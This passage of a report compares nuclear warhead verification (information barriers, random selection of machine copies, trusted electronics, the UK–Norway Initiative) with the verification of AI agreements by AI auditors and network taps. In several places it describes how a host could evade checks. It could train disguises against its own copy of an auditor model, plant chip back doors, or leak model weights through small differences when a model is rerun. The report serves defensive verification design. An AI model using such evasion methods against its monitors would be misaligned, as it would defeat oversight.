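| Source | Plutonium? | Ratio below 0.1? | Mass above 2 kg? | Measured in the demonstration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
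| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2 kg, ratio 0.10 | yes | borderline | borderline | not listed |
| Imitator | no | – | – | yes |

The lights showed the correct result every time. On the last day the operators filled in the groove that marked one container as unclassified, so that the machine would treat its contents as secret, and measured it in secure mode. They also opened a door during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the system shut itself down as designed. But the visitors saw the machine sort only clear cases. The measurements that Kondratov and colleagues describe do not include the fourth source, which sat on both thresholds. *Testing the AVNG* reports that VNIIEF had tested the thresholds beforehand.

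No inspector has used the AVNG. No agreement covered its use, and the IAEA would still have had to authenticate it. Yan and Glaser report that Russia had also decided to put only unclassified forms of plutonium in its Mayak storage facility, which removed the need for a barrier there.

Luke (2010) argues in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that jointly designing a general-purpose measuring system is impossible because the problem is too large. This lesson applies directly to AI auditors. The AVNG's designers had three agreed questions about one metal, and Luke is unsure how they would have managed without that agreement. The project still took far too long, and staff turnover slowed it further.

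### Errors near a threshold

The AVNG's ratio test can show how an honest machine gets things wrong. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and one measurement has a random error of 0.01. (The error here is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely repeated readings spread around the true value.) Readings of an item with a true ratio r then follow a bell curve centred on r, and

chance of failing = 1 − Φ((0.10 − r) / 0.01),

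where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. An item at 0.09 should pass, but it is only one standard deviation from the limit and fails about 16 per cent of the time. An item at 0.07 is three standard deviations away and fails about 0.1 per cent of the time. Mistakes also favour cheats, since an item at 0.11 should fail but passes 16 per cent of the time.

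The parties can reduce random error by averaging repeated measurements. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so four readings halve it to 0.005. They can also add a guard band by setting the machine's pass threshold above or below the agreed limit, so that uncertain results favor one side.

| True ratio | Chance of passing: one reading, line at 0.10 | Average of four, line at 0.10 | One reading, line at 0.12 | Average of four, line at 0.11 |
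|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.09 | 84% | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.11 | 16% | 2% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.13 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 16% | under 0.1% |

Averaging readings helps both sides, while a guard band alone helps one at the other's expense. Moving the threshold to 0.12 almost always clears the honest host's item at 0.09, but it also passes most items at 0.11. With four averaged readings and a threshold of 0.11, honest hosts are safe from false alarms and items at 0.13 almost never pass, but the parties have to accept that an item at 0.11 will pass about half the time.

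Repeating a measurement does not reduce an error that is the same every time. If the detector always reads 0.01 too high, the item at 0.09 will fail half the time, whether the result is one reading or the average of a thousand.

A barrier that releases only a pass or fail after each reading hides how close the result was, so the parties have to count passes and failures instead of averaging readings. *Authenticating Nuclear Warheads With High Confidence* (Kütt, Philippe and colleagues, 2014) gives a rule for this. In its main example, a genuine item passes a single test 95 per cent of the time and a fake passes 5 per cent of the time. The machine clears an item after three passes or rejects it after four failures, whichever comes first. This keeps the chance of rejecting a genuine item below 0.1 per cent and the chance of clearing a fake below 1 per cent, with just over three tests per item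 on average. In one simulated batch of 100 items with three fakes, 312 tests found all three. If a fake passes half the time, keeping the error rates that low takes about 18 tests per item on average. The calculation leaves out errors that repeat from one test to the next.

Precise limits can also leak information. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues modelled a container that held one known radioactive isotope and one of two others, and the host wanted to hide which. The machine reported only "valid" or "invalid". With some settings, a single answer could reveal up to 0.8 bits of the one-bit secret if the inspector already knew a good deal. For example, if the inspector has worked out that the container holds either a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium, a "valid" result identifies the metal as cobalt.

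The threshold of 0.1 for plutonium leaves room for error because few items come near it. Weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium differ widely, and the plutonium sources that VNIIEF measured in the demonstration were at 0.07 and 0.25. AI rules may have no such gap. If a rule applies only to training runs above a certain amount of computation, developers can plan runs that stay just below it.

### Checking a sample

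An inspector who can't check all the host's records can check a random sample. If a share v of the records breaks the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss the violations is (1 − v)ⁿ. For v = 1 per cent and n = 300 that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So after 300 clean checks the inspector can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that violations make up less than about 1 per cent of the records. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

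This assumes that the auditor recognises every violation it sees. If it misses one in five, each check finds a violation with probability 0.8v, and the inspector needs about 373 clean checks for the same assurance. Lowering the limit to 0.1 per cent raises the number to about 3,700.

The Trilateral Initiative's experts also used 1 per cent as their working figure, though they never formally adopted it. They reasoned that a state that took back about 1 per cent of the monitored plutonium could be signalling a strategic change, and they planned their sampling around that. For an AI service, that threshold may be far too high. One per cent of ten million conversations a day is 100,000, and a single one could contain instructions for a weapon. Sampling is better at catching a host that breaks a rule routinely than one that needs to break it only once.

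The miss rate can also change, unlike the sensitivity of a radiation counter. A host with its own copy of an open-weight auditor can try disguises until it finds one that the auditor misses nearly every time. No number of checks will then reliably catch violations in that disguise.

False alarms set a limit in the other direction. If the auditor checks 10,000 records a day at a company that has done nothing wrong, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, it will raise ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that the IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. One audited company could therefore generate more alarms than an agency of that size could follow up in person.

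Nearly all the alarms may be false even when some records break the rules. If one record in 100,000 does, the 10,000 records checked each day will include a violation about once every ten days. The auditor will detect four in five of these violations, but it will also raise about a hundred false alarms every ten days. An inspector who treated every alarm as a violation would be wrong more than 99 per cent of the time.

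Counting alarms over a longer period makes cheating easier to detect. If the normal rate is ten alarms a day, the daily count will usually fall between about four and sixteen, so a host whose cheating added three a day would not stand out. Over 30 days, the expected count is 300, with a standard deviation of about 17, and the same cheating would raise the count to 390. But this works only if the two sides have agreed on the normal rate, and a host that cheats during the trial period can inflate that rate.

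### When the light turns red

Information barriers make a fault and detected cheating look alike, because they hide the details that would distinguish the two. Engineers on the early American prototypes ran into this problem even without any cheating. Langner and colleagues report intermittent failures that appeared only in secure mode, which hid the cause, and that took the team a great deal of time to track down. They suggested letting the host alone read error codes on a private display. That would help with repairs, but an inspector would have to take the host's word for what the codes were.

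The host's behaviour reveals little either, because the contents are secret and both honest and dishonest hosts will refuse to open the container. In an AI audit, a hash mismatch may be caused by a tampered file, a copying error or a faulty memory chip. If the inspector routinely accepts malfunction as an explanation, a cheat can use the same excuse, but if the inspector never accepts it, an agreement with ten false alarms a day will collapse within a week. When the Trilateral Initiative ended, its experts had not settled how to resolve an anomaly or what it would mean for the remaining items.

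One reply is to agree in advance on a series of steps, each of which reveals a little more. In the nuclear case, the parties could repeat the measurement, then check the machine with an unclassified source, then compare the item with a template. Kane and colleagues recommend the template comparison for resolving anomalies after a quicker attribute test. An AI version might rerun the check, then release the hash of the suspect record, then show the record to a few cleared people. The working draft for network taps and a sealed room calls for a procedure of this kind, which must end in a finding of either technical error or malice, but leaves the steps to negotiators. An inspector might welcome false alarms as chances to learn more about the host, so the parties would need to limit how often anyone can go beyond the first step or two.

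The design in which both sides sign a plan includes an appeals procedure. After an alarm, the host has a fixed time to submit more evidence or propose a follow-up question that the inspector accepts as fair. The evidence stays secret because the same protected machine evaluates it, using prompts that both sides have signed. A public log records every appeal, including rejected ones, which exposes a host that keeps appealing until something works. The designers reason that a false alarm always leaves some evidence that would clear the host, so they would make the auditor deliberately over-suspicious and use appeals to correct its mistakes.

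This would work well in some cases. If a training file resembles a forbidden virus protocol because both quote the same old textbook, the host can submit the textbook. It's much harder to prove that a passage did not come from another model's summary of the forbidden collection. The host also writes or selects the evidence, and it can rehearse its appeal on its own copy of the auditor without any entry in the public log. Appeals can correct false alarms but not missed violations, because no host appeals against a clean result. Suppose appeals clear nine in ten false alarms but also one in five real violations. The ten alarms a day fall to one, but the auditor's miss rate rises from 20 to 36 per cent and the 373 checks become about 467.

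A third machine, from a supplier that both sides accept, could break ties. Suppose three auditors vote, and each wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless records. If their mistakes are unrelated, requiring two of them to agree will cut false alarms from ten a day to about one a month, and the miss rate from 20 per cent to about 10. However, models trained on much the same text are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes, and even a single model may answer inconsistently. The host also has to let another party's equipment near its secrets. A third machine suits disputes with one right answer, such as whether a recomputed reply matches the recorded one.

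Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections when it detects an anomaly. Unusual use of computing power would trigger an inspection automatically, because states have been reluctant to demand one when the suspect has a powerful patron. In their review of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, multilateral agreements used inspectors from a standing institution in about 47 per cent of cases, against 5 per cent for bilateral ones. A neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Human inspectors can follow up evidence that nobody planned for, but they also remember any secrets they see. Good ones are expensive too, since international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

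These replies work better in sequence than as alternatives. Reruns and a third machine can deal with random faults, appeals can deal with misunderstandings, and people would see only the remaining cases. With ten alarms a day, the automatic stages would have to settle all but a few each month.

### Questions without a number

A mass of plutonium can be compared with a number, but deciding whether a training run is dangerous requires judgement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues list this difference among the points where the comparison with arms control fails.

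The gap is narrower than it looks, because nuclear verification also began with a question that no instrument could answer, "Is this a warhead?" The Trilateral Initiative replaced it with three measurable questions about plutonium, using a two-kilogram threshold set by convention rather than physics. Negotiators on AI could similarly replace "Is this dangerous?" with questions about how much computation a training run used, whether its data included anything on an agreed list, and how the finished model scored on an agreed test of weapons knowledge. The drawback, which Kane and colleagues identified for nuclear attributes, is that a host can meet every published criterion and still do what the agreement was meant to prevent.

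The auditor's error rate is harder to measure. VNIIEF could make a plutonium source of 1,000 grams, certified to within 5 grams, and check whether the right lights came on, but no laboratory can certify a training run as dangerous. All the calculations above start from a known error rate, which nobody can measure without test cases whose right answers both sides accept.

The two sides could assemble such cases together. Their experts would separately judge a set of invented or already public examples, and the cases they agreed on would serve as the test. Disagreements would show where the rule is vague, and the auditor could answer "unsure" there and pass the case to people, much as a guard band sets aside readings too close to the limit. By the same arithmetic as before, 300 harmless cases without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1 per cent, so supporting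 the 0.1 per cent assumed above would take about 3,000. The cases would also have to resemble the host's real data, which the inspector can't see. The AVNG's designers had the same difficulty with their unclassified plutonium. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so the experts would need to renew the set about that often.

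## Letting both sides check the machine

Agreed thresholds and appeals help only if both sides trust the machine that applies them. *Defining the Questions* (Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, assumes that the host supplies and handles the equipment. It also assumes that no part that has recorded a secret may leave the host's country or be tested by the inspector. Inspectors may watch and give instructions within an agreed procedure.

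Under these conditions, an inspector can learn about the machine in use only by taking apart another one built to the same design. Researchers at Los Alamos worked out a procedure for this. Its main difficulty is making sure the two machines are the same.

### Who builds it

Traditionally, one party builds the machine and the other checks it afterwards. In most IAEA inspections, the agency designs, builds and authenticates the instrument, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. This suits civil plants, where few readings are secret and the host has little to fear from a foreign instrument. With warhead material, the roles have tended to reverse. The host designs, builds and certifies the machine, and the inspector then gets a chance, often a very limited one, to authenticate it. MacArthur and colleagues give the example of the Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration,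 which American laboratories staged in 2000 with a machine that measured six attributes.

Whichever side goes second has the harder job, because it has to look for anything the other side may have hidden in a finished product. MacArthur and colleagues therefore propose that the two sides start together:

1. **Joint development.** The parties draw up the design together and share as much of the building and testing as they can. Each keeps an identical "gold copy".
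2. **Certification.** The host examines several copies until it is satisfied that none of them can leak.
3. **Random choice.** The inspector picks one copy to use and one or more to take home. The rest go into storage as spares, under both sides' seals.
4. **Laboratory examination.** At home, the inspector can run any test on its copies, including tests that destroy them. The simplest is to check whether the machine matches its documents.
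5. **Joint functional testing.** Both sides test the chosen copy in the host's building, probably shortly before the inspection.
6. **Use.** The chosen copy measures the secret item.

Both sides rely on the joint design. The host also relies on its own certification, and it never has to let the inspector touch a machine that has been exposed to secret information. The inspector also relies on the random choice and the two rounds of testing.

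Joint development was only partly tried with the AVNG, a plutonium-measuring instrument that Russia built with American money, but Britain and Norway later built a device together. Hauck and colleagues think that designing a machine together could persuade scientists and politicians in the other country who doubt that authentication is in their interest. If the host instead builds the machine alone and hands over complete documents, Hauck and colleagues expect the process to take more time and money, because the inspector has to make sense of the documents afterwards.

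Functional testing is difficult in nuclear verification. Detectors are normally tested with a source whose properties are unknown to the designer and not stored in the machine. Here the source would be kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside the host's own building. MacArthur and colleagues think the parties could make reference sources that the host owns and the inspector trusts, but they find it hard to see how anyone could put one in the machine without the host knowing which it was. A host that knows what is in the machine can set a hidden switch to give the right answer. The Americans who watched the AVNG demonstration chose one of the sources themselves, but Russian operators loaded it. A pulse generator that imitates a detector's signals would avoid the need to handle plutonium, but it would not test the detectors themselves. In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues knew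 of no thorough study of which tests a host could allow on site.

### Design rules

MacArthur and colleagues list 14 design principles, and ten of them serve both certification and authentication. Two matter mainly to the host and two mainly to the inspector, but neither side has reason to oppose any of them.

| Rule | Host's reason | Inspector's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the design simple | A reading has fewer ways out | A hidden switch has fewer places to hide |
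| Include only the functions the job needs | A spare port could carry the secret out | Spare capacity could hold a program that changes the result |
| Allow no "black boxes" | An unexplained part might be a transmitter | An unexplained part might be a switch |
| Store nothing secret once the power is off | Staff can move or store the machine safely | The host has less reason to keep it out of reach |
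| Make sure that failures release nothing | Neither an accident nor sabotage can cause a leak | The inspector does not receive weapon secrets by mistake |
| Seal the machine so that tampering shows | A useful extra, since the machine is already in the host's building | The inspector can tell whether the host has opened it |

The documents must be detailed enough for an outsider to build the machine from them. The rules also apply to inspection procedures, because a side cannot check a step it does not understand, just as it cannot check an unmarked chip.

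Engineers have often failed to follow these rules. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the earlier information barriers and finds that most of their builders praised simplicity but few achieved it. The American system that measured six attributes used five computers, four to collect data and one to combine them. Its successor ran Windows XP and other commercial software, so an inspector would have had to trust a large amount of code unrelated to measuring plutonium.

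### How much random choice helps

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, Los Alamos, 2010) warns that people often treat random selection as a cure-all. Random selection moves the inspector's examination from a few supervised hours in the host's building to a laboratory in the inspector's own country, but it does not authenticate anything itself. The inspector must still do that in the laboratory, where there is enough time to reverse-engineer the machine completely.

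A worked example shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that the host presents N copies and has secretly rigged R of them. The inspector uses one and takes h others home. The host succeeds if the copy in use is rigged and all those in the laboratory are clean, which happens with probability

(R / N) × C(N − R, h) / C(N − 1, h),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With ten copies, five of them rigged and one taken home, that is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent. If the inspector takes three home, the chance falls to 6 per cent, and the laboratory finds at least one rigged copy 92 per cent of the time. In the remaining 2 per cent of cases, all four copies the inspector picked are clean, so the host gains nothing but escapes detection.

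A shrewd host would not rig half the copies, however.

| Rigged copies out of ten | One taken home: cheating succeeds | One taken home: host caught | Three taken home: cheating succeeds | Three taken home: host caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 28% | 50% | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the inspector takes home three copies from a batch of ten, the host does best by rigging two, which works 13 per cent of the time. A host that rigs only one succeeds 10 per cent of the time however many copies the inspector takes, because the inspector cannot dismantle the copy in use. Taking home all nine of the others would raise the chance of catching this host to 90 per cent, but only a larger batch would lower the host's chance of success, which would be 1 per cent with 100 copies.

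Making 100 complete machines would be expensive, which is one reason MacArthur and colleagues recommended in 2010 that designers build the machine from small modules. Their example is a neutron detector assembled from six slabs. Modules cost less to duplicate, and the inspector can take a sample of them home to examine more easily than a whole detector. A part's complexity matters less once it is small enough to take away, because a laboratory has time to study it. But very small parts are easier to lose track of.

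Whether the host is deterred depends on what it loses by getting caught. If it rigs one of ten copies and the inspector takes three of them away to test, the host is three times as likely to be exposed as to succeed. If it tried this with a fresh batch every year for five years, the laboratory would have an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one rigged copy.

All these figures assume that nobody alters or swaps the copies after the inspector chooses them. The inspector has to keep a chain of custody on the chosen machine until the inspection, inside a building that the host controls, and on the take-home copies until they reach the laboratory. A host that can secretly swap the inspector's take-home copy for a clean one can rig all ten and rely on the swap instead of the draw. If the inspector takes only one copy, this gives the host better odds when the swap works more than 28 per cent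 of the time.

Hauck and colleagues consulted an organisational psychologist and read research on stage magic to understand this threat. People tend to miss a change when something else has their attention, though most are sure they would notice. A fire alarm, a medical emergency or a birthday cake could distract inspectors while someone swaps one box for another. The researchers advise inspectors to seal each copy as soon as they choose it, to keep a clear boundary between themselves and their hosts, and to note any moment when they feel distracted.

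Magicians also "force" a choice, steering a volunteer to a particular card while letting them believe they chose freely. A host could do the same without breaking any rule, by running the schedule late and putting one copy nearest the power socket. If this raised the chance of the inspector using the single rigged copy from one in ten to one in two, cheating would succeed half the time. An inspector who also checked three of the other copies at random would catch the host only 17 per cent of the time. Inspectors can prevent forcing by choosing copies with their own dice. The host has no reason to object, since it has already certified every copy.

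Johnston and Warner tested security equipment for weaknesses at Argonne National Laboratory. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2010), they report often finding procedures, including in international nuclear safeguards, that look protective but would barely hinder a determined adversary. Choosing at random among ten sealed boxes could easily become such a procedure if nobody tested the seals and the escorts as hard as the machine.

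The arithmetic also holds only if the laboratory recognises a rigged copy when it examines one. Random choice is useless if the laboratory spots none of them, and if it spots only half, a host that rigs all ten copies succeeds 50 per cent of the time when the inspector takes one home.

Microchips make this a real possibility. In 2023, researchers in Germany looked for deliberate changes in four chips, each made with smaller features than the last, by comparing electron-microscope images with the original designs. They missed some changes on the chip with the smallest features. *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a report from CASA, a computer-security research group in Bochum, describes their hope that better images and machine learning would let them find the rest. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images and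 found that the chips themselves were part of the problem. Designers assemble chips from libraries of ready-made circuit blocks, and the libraries for all four chips contained blocks that did different things but looked the same, or nearly the same, under the microscope. In most such pairs, one block gave the opposite output to the other.

Dorschel and colleagues used these look-alikes to design a working back door in an open-source processor that would let a program give itself privileges it should not have. An attacker would need only to alter the design file on its way to the factory. Software can identify the look-alike blocks in advance, and designers can avoid them with little effect on the chip's size or speed. But this helps only if both sides trust the design. Dorschel and colleagues assume an honest designer and an attacker who can only swap one block for another, while a state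 that runs its own factory could make subtler changes, such as altering the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing the layout. More sensitive microscopy can reveal some of these changes, but examining a whole chip would be expensive and difficult.

### Electronics for two rivals

Weapons laboratories have tried to avoid this problem by building electronics simple enough for both sides to understand. *Trusted Processor* by Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007), a joint paper from the Russian weapons laboratory VNIITF and Sandia National Laboratories, describes one such design. Earlier designs filtered the data before analysis, so the parties had to decide how much to discard. The trusted processor would analyse all the data inside the barrier and release only the result.

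Kryukov and colleagues divided the hidden switch into two parts, something in the machine that can change the result and a channel through which the host turns it on. They were confident of finding any switch in the software, because a reviewer with full documentation can read every instruction. Documentation cannot rule out a switch in a chip, because it does not show the actual layout of the silicon. The designers therefore tried to block the channel as well. They put the processor in a shielded case, added detectors for stray signals, and considered filling the likely frequencies with noise. A fixed delay before each result would keep the timing from revealing anything.

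The designers also made the hardware easy to inspect. The circuit boards have only two layers, so an inspector can follow every connection by eye, without X-rays. The case comes apart in sections, and engineers can attach test equipment without moving any module. Switching between the open mode for tests and the closed mode for secret items resets the hardware, which stops anyone from changing modes unnoticed.

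Ready-made computers failed these tests because general-purpose processors need supporting chips with many functions the job does not use, and commercial modules have multilayer boards and hidden contacts. Kryukov and colleagues preferred a digital signal processor, a chip made for fast arithmetic on measurements, on a board of their own design. They suggested buying the chips on the open market from several makers. Tolk, who worked on the project, calls such anonymous purchases "blind buys". He would also buy compilers this way, the programs that turn readable code into machine instructions, and would buy enough critical chips at once to last the whole agreement, preferably from one production lot. Blind buying protects against a chip altered for a particular customer, but not against a weakness that the manufacturer built into every copy.

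Sandia later tried dividing the work between the two sides. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) chose a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. An FPGA leaves out many of the ordinary microprocessor functions that the barrier doesn't need. The same hardware could also serve several kinds of detector, so the parties would not have to restart their checks for each one.

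*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) adds a division of labour between host and inspector. Engineers call the part of a barrier that handles secrets the red side and the part that shows the result the black side. The host supplies the red hardware, and the inspector writes the firmware, the low-level program that configures it. Each party also brings its own black side. The host can then be fairly sure that the hardware has no hidden transmitter, and the inspector knows which calculation the machine is supposed to perform.

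The host still has to read the inspector's firmware closely, since a program could encode part of the secret in when or how it reports an allowed answer. The inspector still has to trust that the host's chip runs the firmware as written, because the chip could contain a hidden switch. But the switch would now have to work with a program that the host did not write, and the inspector could change that program after the host had built the chip.

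Kütt and Glaser built their detector around the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple IIe home computer. It has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions, and enthusiasts have mapped every one of them from photographs and built working replicas. Such a chip has little room for a hidden switch, and it is implausible that anyone in the 1970s planted one to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet designed.

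The machine compares an item with a template. It counts 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes, and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. Then it adds up the differences between the measured count in each bin, Mᵢ, and the template's count, Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

A bin that should hold 10,000 counts adds 1 to the total if it holds 10,100, and 100 if it holds 11,000. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 and stressed that real negotiators would have to choose their own. They measured a cobalt source 150 times alone and 150 times with a weak caesium source added, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

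The prototype still has modern parts, including a power module and a converter that turns the detector's pulses into numbers. The inspector also has to know that the 6502 is genuine, since someone could put a new chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser planned to compare chips with the known design by X-ray microscopy, or to confirm their age directly. They were also considering storing the program and the template on punched cards, so people could see the data.

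An AI auditor could not run on such hardware. One of the smaller open-weight models that Duddu and He tested as auditors has about 8 billion parameters, and it needs roughly that many multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. Even with enough memory, a 6502 running at a million cycles a second, with perhaps 100 cycles per multiplication, would take about nine days to produce a single word or part of one.

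None of this work has produced a machine that both sides accept. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) reported that almost thirty years of research had not produced a viable and widely accepted system. Kütt and Glaser would consider a system successful if the host did not object to its measuring secret items and the inspector had high confidence in the result. That confidence might require access to the equipment afterwards.

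### Devices that each side trusts alone

The designers of the network taps for AI data centres see this record as a reason to stop looking for a chip that both sides trust. Nuclear researchers spent three decades on jointly trusted electronics and got no further than very simple devices. AI chips are far more complicated, and nobody has an accepted way to prove that a complex chip contains nothing hidden. The working draft that combines the taps with a sealed room therefore urges researchers to give mutually trusted chips a much lower priority. A state can, with effort, come to trust a device it built or bought itself. So each side should use its own devices, connect them with parts simple enough for both to inspect, and check the other's output.

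*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* shows how this would work. The inspector's device reads the host's traffic, computes hashes and sends them out over an optical fibre. The host worries that the device will also send something else, so an optical splitter gives the host a copy of the outgoing signal. Since the host has the same traffic, it can compute the hashes itself and check that they match.

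That would not reveal a message hidden in the exact timing or colour of the light, so the host puts its own device on the line to read the bits and resend them on a fixed schedule. Because the host's device could alter the hashes, another splitter beyond it returns a copy to the inspector's device, which checks that they came through intact.

Some steps need random numbers, and a side that chose them alone could hide a message in them. Each side's device therefore commits to a number, and the devices reveal the numbers only once neither can be changed. The gateway combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the host's number is 1011 and the inspector's is 0110, the result is 1101, which neither side could have controlled. A side that disliked the result could still pretend that its device had failed, so the parties would have to limit how many failures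 they excuse.

Rerunning an AI model needs powerful chips that neither side may fully trust, so the working draft withholds the host's declared answer from them. A small, simple device gives the chip the inputs and compares the chip's answer with the declared one. Unless the host has a hidden way to pass the expected answer to the chip, the chip can match it only by doing the calculation. Radiation counters could not be checked against each other this exactly, because two detectors in front of the same warhead never record quite the same number of gamma rays.

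AI calculations do not always repeat exactly either, and this is the design's largest known gap. If the inspector tolerates small differences when it reruns a model, a dishonest host can hide information in them. The taps' designers estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits for each token, the word or word fragment a model produces at each step. At that rate, a host with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could smuggle out about 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the host controls every reply. The technical logs the host must keep for reruns could remove most of the differences, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has released software that makes a large model's output repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

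The taps also help only if all communication passes through them. The host owns the building and may want to communicate secretly with its own computers by radio, through the power lines or through changes in heat. The design leaves those channels to physical security, which shifts the dispute from chips to walls, power filters and guards. Nobody has yet built the complete device. In simulation, the design handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other teams have built hardware that does similar filtering at that higher speed.

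Some states can also trust their own devices more easily than others. The United States and China can each draw on a domestic electronics industry, but a smaller country that wanted to inspect a data centre would probably buy its equipment from one of them or from an ally. Blind buying would help, as would pooling purchases with other small states.

Other researchers are still working on ways to trust the chips themselves. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, agree that no single technique gives enough protection. They propose combining several, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips. Neutral bodies would do the checking, and manufacturers would have ways to share data without exposing trade secrets. The aim is to let rivals measure how far they can trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees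 Part III*, examine how states could use a guarantee processor, a component on each AI chip that makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Taps on the outside lines cannot provide such claims about a training run.

The nuclear record is weaker evidence against chips than it first appears. No treaty ever needed the machines, so no government had to decide how much assurance was enough. Inspectors also could not dismantle equipment that had measured a warhead, whereas they could take AI chips at random from a working data centre and examine them destructively in a laboratory, provided the host had erased them first. But the microscope studies suggest that a laboratory can miss a well-made alteration, and a new component on every AI chip would take years to reach data centres. Cross-checked devices therefore seem the better choice for an agreement in the next few years.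 The taps' designers would welcome trustworthy chips as an extra layer.

Even this approach needs some things that both sides trust. They have to accept the splitters and fibres, though random selection should work much better for these than for chips, since a laboratory can establish that a piece of glass contains no circuits. They have to agree on the hash function and on who guards the room, and they need some assurance that no undeclared data centre exists elsewhere. If an AI auditor judges the records, both sides will probably run the same open-weight model on their own computers. Cross-checking would then expose a rigged computer, but a flaw in the model would give both sides the same wrong answer.

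## The UK–Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together in 2007, putting into practice the joint development that the Los Alamos procedure calls for. Their partnership, the UK–Norway Initiative, was the first between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to work on verifying warhead dismantlement. They built an instrument and rehearsed the inspections in which it would be used.

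### Why a state without warheads took part

Britain had studied the subject alone since 1998. At the 2005 review conference of the NPT, which the treaty's members hold every five years, it offered to work with other governments, and a Norwegian group reviewed the British studies. According to Cliff and colleagues, the reviewers thought the British had tended to start from the technologies available when they should have started from what verification needed. They also found that the studies contained little about the inspectors. They advised keeping the equipment simple and familiar, and letting the other side take it apart completely if it wished.

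In early 2007 Britain's Ministry of Defence and its Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) met four Norwegian institutes: the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority and the seismic research centre NORSAR. VERTIC, a London verification organisation, joined as an independent observer. Cliff and colleagues wrote their history for VERTIC.

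*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper for the next review conference, says Norway wanted to find out how a state without nuclear weapons could add to confidence in another state's disarmament. Norway also had a legal stake, because Article VI of the treaty commits every member, with or without nuclear weapons, to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The participants also thought other countries would be slow to accept a verification system unless states without nuclear weapons had a part in it. According to Cliff and colleagues, Britain wanted such states to understand how complicated dismantlement is, and regarded workable inspection procedures as a bonus.

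The two countries swapped roles for the first exercises, in 2008 and 2009, to comply with the treaty's ban on passing on weapons knowledge. Norway played Torland, a nuclear power, and Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons that sends inspectors. The Norwegian hosts had no weapon design to reveal to the British inspectors, who already knew how to build a bomb. Planners held both exercises in Norway, used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and invented a weapons laboratory for Torland with generic buildings that any nuclear power might have.

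The swap also made each side see the problem from the other's position. But the Norwegians had never had nuclear weapons secrets to protect, so they had to decide for themselves what seemed worth hiding. The exercises are therefore better evidence about how hosts and inspectors bargain than about which facts a real host would refuse to release.

### One design, two machines

The partners agreed on a single design, and each country built a copy. A germanium detector, which distinguishes gamma rays of very similar energies, sends its signals to an electronic unit. The unit compares the energies with those of the material the host has declared. It shows a green light if it finds that material and a red one if it finds none or too little, then immediately deletes the data. The machine is portable and runs on batteries. The engineers used standard commercial components so that nobody would have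 to take an unfamiliar part on trust.

The designers also divided the electronics into modules, which eases the dispute over which side gets to inspect the equipment last in private. Before a measurement, the inspector can ask the host to replace any module with a spare and can then examine the one removed. After a measurement, the host could in principle release every module except the one that processed the data. An inspector who doubts a result can therefore still examine most of the machine, but not the module where a hidden switch would be most useful to a host trying to cheat. Cliff and colleagues point to another gap, the connection between the detector and the barrier. The detector receives the full signal, so someone could copy or alter it before the trusted software handles it.

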